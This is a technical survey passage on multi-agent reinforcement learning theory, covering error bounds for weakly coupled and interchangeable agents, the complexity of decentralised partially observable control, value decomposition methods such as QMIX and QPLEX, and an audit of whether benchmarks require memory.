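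The entropy bonus adds a further loss. The objective averages rewards over agents but uses the entropy of the joint action, which can reach n ln A for n agents with A actions each. The optimal policy with the bonus can therefore earn up to τ · n · ln A less per step than the best policy without it. For 100 agents with five actions each and τ = 0.001, that limit is 0.16, when the largest possible average reward is 1. Keeping the limit constant as the team grows requires reducing τ in proportion to 1/n, which makes the policies more sensitive to distant states.

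## What remains when every agent affects every other

The theorems for networks depend on the distance between agents, but in a fully connected team every agent is one hop from every other, so truncating at one hop still includes everyone. Truncating at zero hops excludes all other agents, and discounting alone then guarantees only that the error is at most γ times the largest possible value, or 90% of that value at γ = 0.9. Variable elimination doesn't help either, because its largest step on such a graph must consider every joint action.

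Faster decay requires weak coupling. Qu and colleagues require the influences on each agent, including its own, to sum to less than 1. In a team of 100 agents that influence one another equally, each agent's influence on another must therefore be below about 0.01. If the agent's own state and action already account for 0.5, the limit is about 0.005. The spectral-radius test of Chakraborty and colleagues is no easier to pass in this case, because the spectral radius equals this sum when all influences are equal.

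When the influences on each agent sum to exactly this limit of 1, the team's starting state can matter forever. Suppose each of 100 agents copies the state, 0 or 1, of a randomly chosen teammate at every step. Each of an agent's 99 teammates has an influence of 1/99 on it, so the influences sum to 1. The expected share of agents in state 1 never changes, but random drift eventually puts all agents in the same state. The probability that this is state 1 equals the initial share of agents in state 1.

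Coupling is manageable even when every agent affects every other, provided the total influence on each agent is small. For example, if the influences on each agent sum to 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that ignores all its teammates misjudges its value by at most 8% of the largest possible value.

### Independent learners and their error floor

*Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two algorithms whose agents ignore one another. The team reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards, each of which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on that agent's own state and action. In independent Q-learning, each agent explores with a fixed policy and updates a table of values for its own states and actions as if it were alone. In independent natural actor-critic, each agent alternates between estimating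 the value of its current policy and shifting that policy towards better actions.

An agent's own states don't form a Markov chain if its teammates affect them, so the single-agent proofs don't apply directly. Jin and colleagues instead analyse the algorithms as if transitions were independent, then bound the error from this replacement. Their measure of coupling, the dependence level, is

E = min over P̂ of max over (s, a) of TV(P(· | s, a), P̂(· | s, a)),

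where P̂ ranges over all models with independent transitions and TV is total variation distance. For n agents, the gap to the best centralised policy is at most a learning error plus

- 8nγE/(1 − γ)³ for independent Q-learning,
- 8nγE/(1 − γ)⁴ for independent natural actor-critic.

The learning error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, but the other term stays fixed. The table gives this fixed error for ten agents at γ = 0.9, where the team's value can't exceed 100.

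| Dependence level | Independent Q-learning | Independent natural actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 0.001 | 72 | 720 |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 72,000 |

The Q-learning bound is useless once E exceeds 0.0014, and the actor-critic bound once E exceeds 0.00014. Shorter horizons raise the limit, which for Q-learning is about 0.06 at γ = 0.5.

Large teams easily exceed these limits because E compares distributions over the whole team's next state. In the earlier example of a switch that moves 100 agents' probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6, E is at least 0.34. E would stay below 0.0014 only if the switch changed each probability by no more than about 0.0003.

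Jin and colleagues call the fixed error a fundamental limit of independent learning, but they prove only an upper bound, and the actual loss can be zero. Suppose a shared fair coin sends two agents either both to state 0 or both to state 1. The closest independent model is about 0.41 away, but when rewards are additive this correlation does no harm, so independent Q-learning still finds the team optimum.

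The dependence level may still help compare designs. Jin and colleagues tested a three-agent system in which two agents could share information and act as one. The three possible pairings had dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Over 100 runs, both algorithms performed best with the pairing at 0.5, although the Q-learning bound at that level is informative only for γ below 0.17.

A further problem with the actor-critic theorem is its assumption that every policy visits every combination of joint state and action with at least some fixed positive probability. A policy that never takes one of its actions violates this, and the theorem's growing step sizes push agents towards such policies. The Q-learning theorem needs only an exploration policy that keeps reaching every combination.

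### Sampling from interchangeable agents

Stronger coupling is manageable if the agents are interchangeable, because then only the number of agents in each state matters. A team of 100 agents with two states each has about 10³⁰ joint states but only 101 possible counts. Mean-field methods replace the joint state with these counts or with the share of agents in each state, and subsampling methods estimate the shares from a few agents.

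Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, study one global agent and n identical local agents. Each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's state. The global agent sees its own state and those of k local agents. Local agents affect one another only through the global agent's choices. Training alternates between two updates:

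1. The local policy stays fixed, and the global agent runs value iteration on a simulated system with only k local agents.
2. The global policy stays fixed, and the local agents learn a shared best response to it. Because the global agent reacts to k local states at once, the algorithm simulates k copies of a local agent and lets them choose in turn.

After each update, the algorithm accepts the new policy if its estimated value is clearly higher and rejects it if the value is clearly lower. Training stops if the difference is within a tolerance. During execution, the global agent draws a new random sample of k local agents at every step.

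The error falls as 1/√k because the error in the sampled shares falls at that rate. If half of all robots have a low battery, the share in a sample of 100 has a standard error of five percentage points, whether the team has ten thousand robots or a million. Anand and Karmarkar prove that the algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium with a Nash gap of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large. With two local states, two global actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is smaller than the largest possible gap only when k exceeds about 78,000. With two local states, doubling k can also multiply the bound on training samples by about 360.

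The result is an equilibrium that may not be optimal, for two reasons. First, the agents may be unable to represent the optimal policy, because it may depend on the full joint state, which no agent sees. Second, alternating updates stop when neither the global policy nor the local policy can improve alone, even if changing both together would help. Suppose every agent chooses its next mode, A or B, at each step, and the team's reward is the average of the following rewards across local agents.

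| | Local agent in mode A | Local agent in mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Global agent in mode A | 10 | 1 |
| Global agent in mode B | 6 | 7 |

The local agents choose at random when training starts, so the global agent averages 5.5 in mode A and 6.5 in mode B. It therefore chooses B, the local agents respond with B, and training stops at a reward of 7 instead of 10. Increasing k would not change this outcome.

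*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the stronger guarantee that the gap to the optimal policy is of order 1/√k, where k is the number of agents sampled. Its bound contains the factor √((n − k + 1)/(2nk)), which depends on both the sample's size and its share of the n agents in the team. With 1,000 agents, this factor is 0.067 when 100 are sampled and 0.0007 when all are.

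### Unequal influence and different types

In many dense teams, the agents are not fully interchangeable. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) allows some pairs of agents to interact more strongly than others. A function called a graphon gives the interaction strength for each pair of positions. Each agent samples k others, choosing those with stronger influence more often, and acts on its own state and the share of sampled agents in each state. For this model, the paper's bound on the gap to the optimal policy is again of order 1/√k. In simulations of warehouse robots, returns rose steadily with k.

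The method handles different kinds of agents by including each agent's type in its state, which quickly increases the number of samples needed. That number grows as k^(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions per agent. With two states and two actions, the exponent is 4, but it rises to 40 if there are ten types of such agents.

Strong direct coupling is a problem even when all agents are identical. Suppose each of a million agents moves to state 1 with probability 0.5 + 3(m − 0.5), clipped to [0, 1], where m is the share of agents in state 1. The reward is m. A share slightly above one half quickly grows to 1, and a share slightly below it falls to 0. From m = 0.502, the full team almost always ends at 1. A simulated team of 500 agents starting from the same share ends at 0 about 40% of the time, because its random fluctuations are larger than the initial 0.002 margin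 above one half. At γ = 0.9, the two teams' values differ by more than 2 out of a possible 10.

The proof by Anand and colleagues bounds this difference by a constant times the distance between the two starting shares. That distance is zero here, so the step fails, and the proof doesn't establish the 1/√k rate for teams that amplify small differences faster than discounting shrinks them. The model with a global agent avoids this problem because its local agents don't react to one another directly.

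### Independent learners that reach the team optimum

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, require neither weak coupling nor similar agents. Every agent sees the global state and its own rewards, but not its teammates' actions. All agents divide time into the same long phases and do the following in each:

1. Each agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from occasional random actions, and runs Q-learning. This works because its teammates' policies are fixed too.
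2. At the end of the phase, it adds up the estimated values of its policy over all states and compares this score with its best score from the last W phases.
3. If the score is close to that best score or above it, the agent mostly keeps its policy or switches to a best response. With a small probability g, it tries a random policy. If the score is lower, it tries a random policy with a larger probability h.

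The team therefore leaves a poor joint policy more readily than the optimum. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, suitable parameters and long enough phases make the long-run probability of an optimal joint policy at least 1 − ε. The agents keep experimenting, so they may occasionally leave the optimum. In a variant, each agent has a fixed target score. If every optimal policy meets all the targets and every other policy misses them all, the team settles on an optimal policy with probability 1.

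The cost is time. If agents always knew whether the team was at an optimum, the share of phases spent there would be at least

p/(p + ng), with p = (h/M)ⁿ,

where M is the number of deterministic policies available to each agent. Here p is a lower bound on the chance that random experiments take the team directly to a given optimum. For ten agents with five actions and one state, this chance is only about one in ten million per phase, even with h = 1. With ten states, each agent has 5¹⁰ policies, and the chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Best responses can shorten the search, but not when the team is at an inferior equilibrium that agents can leave only together.

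The window W also has to be long enough for the agents to remember an optimal score. Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated two agents with two actions and two states, using phases of 5,000 to 10,000 steps. With g = 0.001 and h = 0.101, the formula guarantees the optimum in only 24% of phases, and the proof requires a window of at least 280 million phases. The simulated team used a window of 30 phases and was at the optimum in 97.2% of phases. The algorithm can therefore do much better than its guarantee, at least in a system this small.

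It is not known whether making agents interchangeable removes the need for this search. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) describes finding an independent learner that reaches an approximate global optimum in mean-field teams as an open problem. The existing algorithm it discusses guarantees only that each agent believes it could gain little by changing its own policy alone.

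### Systems that meet none of these conditions

The three approaches replace sparsity with different assumptions, and their guarantees differ accordingly.

| Result | In place of sparsity | End point | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Nearly independent transitions | Team optimum, up to a fixed error | The error bound is informative only for very weak coupling |
| Anand and Karmarkar | Interchangeable local agents | Approximate equilibrium | The equilibrium may be poor |
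| Yongacoglu and colleagues | Every agent sees the global state | Team optimum with high probability | Search time can grow with the number of joint policies |

None of these guarantees is useful for teams of many different, strongly coupled agents. Suppose a factory has 50 different machines, each with two states and two actions. They share a cooling system, so each machine's risk of failure depends heavily on the load from all the others. This coupling is too strong for the independent-learning bound. Treating every machine as its own type gives 100 states per agent, and the sample requirement for graphon subsampling grows as k²⁰⁰. If every machine sees the global state, there are about 10¹⁵ global states, and each machine has 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ policies to search.

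Grouping the most strongly coupled machines, as in the three-agent experiment, could reduce the dependence level. But a group of ten already has about a million combinations of states and actions, and the other 40 machines would still affect the group.

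## What changes when each agent sees only part of the state

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every agent sees the full state. In a Dec-POMDP, where each agent sees only part of it, the best joint policy is much harder to find, and its expected return may be far lower than that of the best policy with full information.

### How hard the best policy is to find

Because agents in a Dec-POMDP generally need memory, a policy has to assign an action to every possible sequence of observations. An agent with two possible observations per step can encounter 2,046 different sequences within ten steps. With two actions, it has 2^2046, or about 10^616, deterministic policies.

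*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a team of two or more agents can earn at least a given reward over a finite number of steps. This places the problem among the hardest whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The table compares it with easier cases, including two from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011).

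| Finite-horizon problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One controller sees the full state | P-complete |
| One controller has partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents each have their own observations | NEXP-complete |
| Agents move and observe independently, and their combined observations reveal the state | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single joint goal and equal action costs | P-complete |

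Bernstein and colleagues' proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether a square grid of a given size can be filled from a given set of tile types while obeying rules about which types may be neighbours. In the team task, the environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its cell, and the team loses 1 if the two tiles break a rule, or if the cells are the same and the tiles differ. The agents can avoid every loss only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A 1,024 × 1,024 grid has over a million cells, but the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal the positions of two of them one bit at a time. A single controller that saw both cells would only have to name two compatible tiles, so the difficulty comes from separating the agents.

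With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for a single agent with partial observations, which is a special case of the team problem. Discounting still allows approximation because late rewards add little to the total. At γ = 0.9 with rewards of at most 1, all rewards after the first 44 steps together add less than 0.1. But an agent with two possible observations can encounter about 35 trillion different sequences of up to 44 observations.

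These results rule out an algorithm that finds the team optimum in polynomial time for every Dec-POMDP, so any theorem that guarantees this needs further assumptions. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximating the optimum has the same worst-case complexity. A particular system may still be easy to solve if the hidden part of the state doesn't affect the best action, or if the last few observations contain everything relevant.

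The complexity is lower when transitions and observations are both independent across agents and the combined observations reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each agent then knows its own local state exactly and needs to remember only that state and the time. For an agent with two local states and two actions, a ten-step policy has 20 entries, so there are about a million possible policies instead of 10^616.

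The problem remains NP-complete because the shared reward still couples the agents' choices. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if, for example, two robots must reach a single pair of goal locations and every move incurs the same penalty. Each robot can then minimise its own expected travel time. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence lowers the complexity when part of the state stays hidden from every agent.

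### A partner that can't see

Even when the best decentralised policy is easy to compute, it can earn less than the team would if every agent saw the full state. The earlier task of matching a signal that only agent 1 sees is an example. The signal is the state, L or R with equal probability, and the team earns 1 if both agents name it correctly and 0 otherwise. This blind-partner game belongs to the NP-complete class in the table but is small enough to solve by hand. The team would always earn 1 if both agents saw the state, but the best decentralised policy earns 0.5 on average, and no learning algorithm or amount of data can raise that.

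Communication can recover much of the return lost when an agent can't see the state. Suppose the state stays fixed, the game repeats, and agent 2 sees agent 1's previous answer. From the second round on, agent 2 can copy that answer, and the team earns 1 each round. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 9.5 out of a possible 10, compared with 5 if agent 2 never learns the state. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication and show that allowing it doesn't change the worst-case complexity.

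The best way for an agent to use its information depends on how the other agents act. Suppose both agents see the state through separate sensors that are each right 60% of the time. An agent acting alone should trust its sensor. But if both agents do so, they are both right only 36% of the time, so they do better by ignoring their sensors and always naming L, which earns 0.5. Trusting the sensors is better only if each is right more than 71% of the time. A controller that saw both readings could earn 0.6.

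Training with the state can hide these losses. In the blind-partner game, if both individual value functions receive the state as an input during training, they can satisfy IGM exactly, and the learned Q_tot correctly assigns 1 to the joint action in which both agents name the state. But agent 2 doesn't have this input when the team acts, so the convergence theorem for the full IGM class applies to a team that earns 1, while the real team earns 0.5.

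In practice, the individual functions usually receive only local observations, while the mixing network receives the state. Agent 2's function must then rank the same action first in both states. If it prefers L, the decomposition can fit the payoffs exactly in state L. In state R, however, the agents choose (R, L), which earns 0. Q_tot can't be higher for (R, R) than for (R, L), even though (R, R) earns 1, so with uniform data the best fit assigns 0.5 to both joint actions. Averaged over the two states, the learned value of the agents' choices is 0.75, but the team earns only 0.5.

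The size of this error depends on the data. If agent 2 prefers L and tries R only 5% of the time, the best fit in state R is 0.05 and the average falls to 0.525. In a longer task, any excess would enter the targets for earlier steps.

### Lossy decomposition

In *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Jin and Tang (2022) call a decomposition lossy if, in some state, the agents' individual choices differ from the joint action that maximises Q_tot. They prove that lossy decompositions exist whenever the state can change without changing the agents' observations. If two states look the same to every agent, the agents must act the same way in both, so the decomposition is lossy unless the states share a best joint action. In their proof, they dismiss that exception as impossible in practice, but it applies whenever the hidden difference doesn't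 change which joint action is best.

Hong and colleagues also argue that these errors accumulate during training, because each target contains the errors of later steps. If each step added an error of 0.1, the total would approach 1 at γ = 0.9. Their method, IGM-DA, trains expert agents that see the full state, together with agents that imitate them using only local observations. It uses DAgger, in which the imitators choose the actions and the experts label the situations that result. According to their analysis, the decomposition error then counts only once.

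This holds for the experts' value function but not for the imitators' reward. If the environment draws a new state in every round of the blind-partner game, the experts' value of 10 is exactly right for agents that see the state, but the imitators lose 0.5 in each round and earn only 5 in total.

Imitation can also miss the best decentralised policy. Suppose each agent may pass instead of naming a state, and the team earns 0.6 if both pass and 0 if only one does. The experts never pass, because they can earn 1 by naming the state. The imitators therefore don't learn to pass and earn 0.5 instead of 0.6.

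To look for lossy decomposition in StarCraft II, Hong and colleagues trained a team with the usual sight range of 9, then trained imitators of it with sight ranges of 9 and 0. With a range of 0, an agent knows only its own attributes and available actions. After comparing the imitators, they concluded that the original strategy relied on information that agents can't get without sight.

They also tested their method on six maps with a sight range of 0. The table gives average win rates for QMIX, QPLEX and DMIX, which learns the distribution of returns.

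| Method | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| QPLEX | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| DMIX | 50.4% | 67.0% |

The results varied widely between maps. With eight soldiers on each side, QMIX won 98.3% of its battles without sight or imitation, so sight was hardly necessary. With three ranged units against five melee units, it won 1.9% without either, and imitation raised this to 43.9%. With the usual sight range of 9, imitation didn't reliably help, and it lowered performance on the three-against-five map.

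### When the mixing network sees the state

The theory of value decomposition under partial observation defines Q_tot on the joint history, which contains all agents' past observations and actions. Common implementations of QMIX and QPLEX instead give the mixing network the current state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what this changes. They define IGM for such methods by averaging over the states s that are possible given the joint history h:

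argmax E[Q_tot(h, s, a) | h] = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)).

QMIX and QPLEX satisfy a stricter condition, under which the agents' individual choices maximise Q_tot in every state. Because the individual functions never receive the state, an agent can't learn to base its actions on hidden information. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that using the state adds no bias to either method. Their proof doesn't extend to Weighted QMIX, whose theory assumes that agents see the full state.

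This conclusion holds for the agents' choices, but the learned values can be biased. Suppose neither agent sees the state in the blind-partner game. Averaged over the two states, (L, L) and (R, R) are both worth 0.5, and QPLEX can fit these averages as closely as needed if its mixing network doesn't receive the state. If the network does receive the state, training fits the payoffs in each state separately. When both agents prefer L, the best fit to uniform data gives (L, L) a value of 1 in state L and 0.5 in state R. The agents choose equally well either way, but giving the network the state raises the average learned value of (L, L) from 0.5 to 0.75.

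Marchesini and colleagues also tested whether the mixing network needs the information in the state by replacing the state with random numbers or zeros in SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. The table shows average returns on one map after they tuned the training settings.

| Method | State | Random numbers | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 15.8 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| QPLEX | 16.2 | 18.0 | 18.3 |

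Before this tuning, random numbers had made QMIX much worse. Results from a single map can't show that the state is generally useless, but they do show that a method with a state-based mixing network may perform well regardless of what the state contains.

Using the state instead of the history also reduces what the mixing network can represent. In their formulation of the full IGM class, Baisero and colleagues write

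Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) · f + b(h),

where w is positive, and f is zero if every agent plays one of its best actions and negative otherwise. The highest value is therefore b(h). Their family of methods, QFIX, builds on this formula. Baisero and colleagues find that QFIX can't represent the full class if w and b depend only on the state. If they depend on both the joint history and the state, QFIX can represent every IGM function of the history, since it can ignore the state.

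In a variant of the blind-partner game, agent 2 sees the state half of the time and otherwise names L. In state R, the team's choice is worth 1 if agent 2 has seen the state and 0 if it hasn't. The value of b must therefore differ between the two histories, but a function of the state alone gives both the same value. In the state-based version of QPLEX, the histories can still affect the highest value, but only through a weighted sum of one term per agent. Baisero and colleagues note that state-based methods often perform well anyway.

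A complete function class doesn't ensure a good policy under partial observation, just as it didn't under full observation. DuelMIX, a method by Marchesini and colleagues, uses the joint history to represent the full class. They tested it on a task in which two agents see only the cell in front of them and have to push a large box together. Each agent learned to push a small box instead. DuelMIX still did better than the other methods, with which usually only one agent delivered a small box, but its agents avoided the part of the task that requires cooperation.

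### Acting on a window of recent observations

An agent can safely forget old observations if they soon stop affecting what it should believe about the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, use this idea to prove convergence for agents that learn separately and never communicate. They make the following assumptions:

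- Transitions are independent, and each agent's observations depend only on its own local state. The agents interact only through their rewards.
- The rewards have a potential structure, which a shared team reward always has.
- Beliefs are filter-stable. If two histories lead to different beliefs about the state, then after the same new action and observation, the total variation distance between those beliefs is at most 1 − ρ times what it was, with ρ above 0.
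- Every observation has a probability of at least β in every local state.
- The policies reached during training visit the histories that matter for the agents' best responses often enough.

Filter stability requires states that change randomly and observations that are noisy enough. It can fail if the state never changes. Suppose a sensor is right 90% of the time, and two histories lead to beliefs of 1% and 10% that a permanent fault is present. If the sensor then reports a fault, the beliefs rise to 8% and 50%, and the gap between them grows from 9 to 42 percentage points.

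Under filter stability, an agent can base its actions on a window of its last m observations and the actions between them. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium of the game in which agents remember only this window is an approximate equilibrium of the real game. With H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, limiting memory this way adds at most 8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1) to the Nash gap. The table shows the window needed to keep this bound below 1 over 20 steps, for an agent with two observations and two actions.

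| ρ | Window length m | Possible full windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 13 | about 34 million |
| 0.1 | the whole episode | about 550 billion |

In each round, every agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes, apart from some random exploration. It uses its own data to estimate how likely each window is to follow another and what reward to expect, then shifts its policy a small step towards the actions with the highest estimated value. With high probability, at least one of the joint policies reached during training is an ε-equilibrium, even if a deviating agent could use its full history, but the theorem doesn't identify which policy it is.

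The bound is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial in the required accuracy but more slowly than an exponential. It doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it can still be very large, because each additional step in the window multiplies the required number of episodes per round by (A/(βε))², where A is the number of actions. With two actions, β = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, this factor is 256.

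The guarantee also permits inferior equilibria, as it does under full observation. In the blind-partner game with the option to pass, the team earns 0.5 if agent 1 names the state and agent 2 always names L. Neither agent can improve on this alone, since the team earns nothing if only one of them passes. The policy is therefore an equilibrium, although the team could earn 0.6.

### Compressing shared information

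Agents that can share some of their information don't need independent transitions. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, let each agent add some of its observations and actions to a common memory. Because this memory would grow without limit, a fixed rule compresses it into one of finitely many internal states. Each agent also compresses its private memory into an internal state, and chooses actions based on both internal states and its latest observation.

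All agents then train their policies by natural policy gradient. Yang and Doan prove that, after T updates, the average Nash gap is at most of order √(n/(aT)) plus a fixed error,

(2√2 · φ_max/(1 − γ)) · √(d² + 3Mnd/(a(1 − γ))).

Here φ_max is the largest one-step value of the potential, which for a team is the largest reward. The compression error d is the largest total variation distance between beliefs based on the full shared memory and beliefs based on its compressed version. The constant a is the smallest probability that a policy gives to an agent's best actions, and 1/M is the smallest frequency with which any combination of memory and observation occurs.

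The bound is useful only if the compression is very accurate. With two agents, γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, M = 10 and a = 0.5, the fixed error is below 1 only if d is below about one millionth. If d = 0.01, the bound is about 98, although the Nash gap can't exceed 10. The theorem also assumes that every agent knows the exact advantage of each action (how much better the action is than the policy's average), so it doesn't bound the number of samples needed. Its target is again an equilibrium, but only among policies that use the chosen compression.

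Yang and Doan compared agents that use the last two steps with agents that use only the current observation. In one task, two agents decide whether to open a door that may hide a tiger. In the other, two transmitters share a channel that can carry only one message at a time. The agents with memory earned more reward in both tasks, and those without it failed to learn the second. But the memory also included the other agent's past observations, so these results don't separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of sharing information.

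### Whether benchmarks test any of this

Good results on standard benchmarks could suggest that practical methods cope with partial observation despite the hardness results. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examine whether those benchmarks require agents to use memory and coordinate. They trained two common policy-gradient methods, IPPO and MAPPO, on 37 scenarios with ten random seeds each. For each method, they compared recurrent networks, which have memory, with reactive networks, which see only the current observation.

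A scenario counted as benefiting from memory if the recurrent policies achieved significantly higher returns and their actions depended on the past beyond what the current observation explained. All 37 scenarios met the second condition, but only 16 met both.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Scenarios | Memory helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Simple movement and signalling | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX | Simplified StarCraft combat | 12 | 12 |
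| MaBrax | Robots with several controllers | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi | Cooperative card game | 1 | 0 |
| Overcooked V1 | Cooking with full observation | 5 | 0 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cooking with hidden information | 11 | 0 |

In the five fully observed scenarios, agents already see the whole state, so memory can't tell them anything more about it. Memory helped in half of the other 32. The largest gain in MPE was on a task that resembles the blind-partner game with a communication channel. A speaker sees the goal and sends messages to a listener, which can't see the goal and has to follow the messages to reach it.

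The audit measures what these algorithms learned, which may differ from what the tasks require. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints, yet the recurrent networks gained no significant advantage. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms failing to use memory. With ten seeds, a test may also miss a small advantage.

To study coordination, Tessera and colleagues estimated how well one agent's behaviour predicts another's. They found that agents' simultaneous actions were dependent in 24 scenarios and that an agent's past behaviour influenced a teammate's later actions in 30. These results describe the policies the agents learned, and other successful policies might not need such dependence. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario passed all their tests.

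The measure of private information is harder to interpret. It estimates how much an agent's history and observation help predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history and observation reveal, and it was positive in 26 scenarios. But if each agent acts only on its own history, its own observation and independent random numbers, other agents' information can't improve the prediction. The exact value is therefore zero for any such decentralised team, however much the task depends on private information, and the positive estimates must come from estimation error due to limited data.

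The comparison of returns doesn't have this problem. If a reactive policy scores as well on a benchmark as one with memory, a high score there is no evidence that a method can infer hidden information from the past. This criticism applies less to StarCraft, since memory helped in every SMAX scenario. But QMIX's 98.3% win rate without sight shows that individual maps may require little information about the surroundings.

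Comparing recurrent and reactive policies can miss the reward that a team loses to partial observation. In the blind-partner game with a new state in every round, both policies earn 0.5. Adding a third team whose agents see the full state while acting would show the loss, because that team would earn 1.
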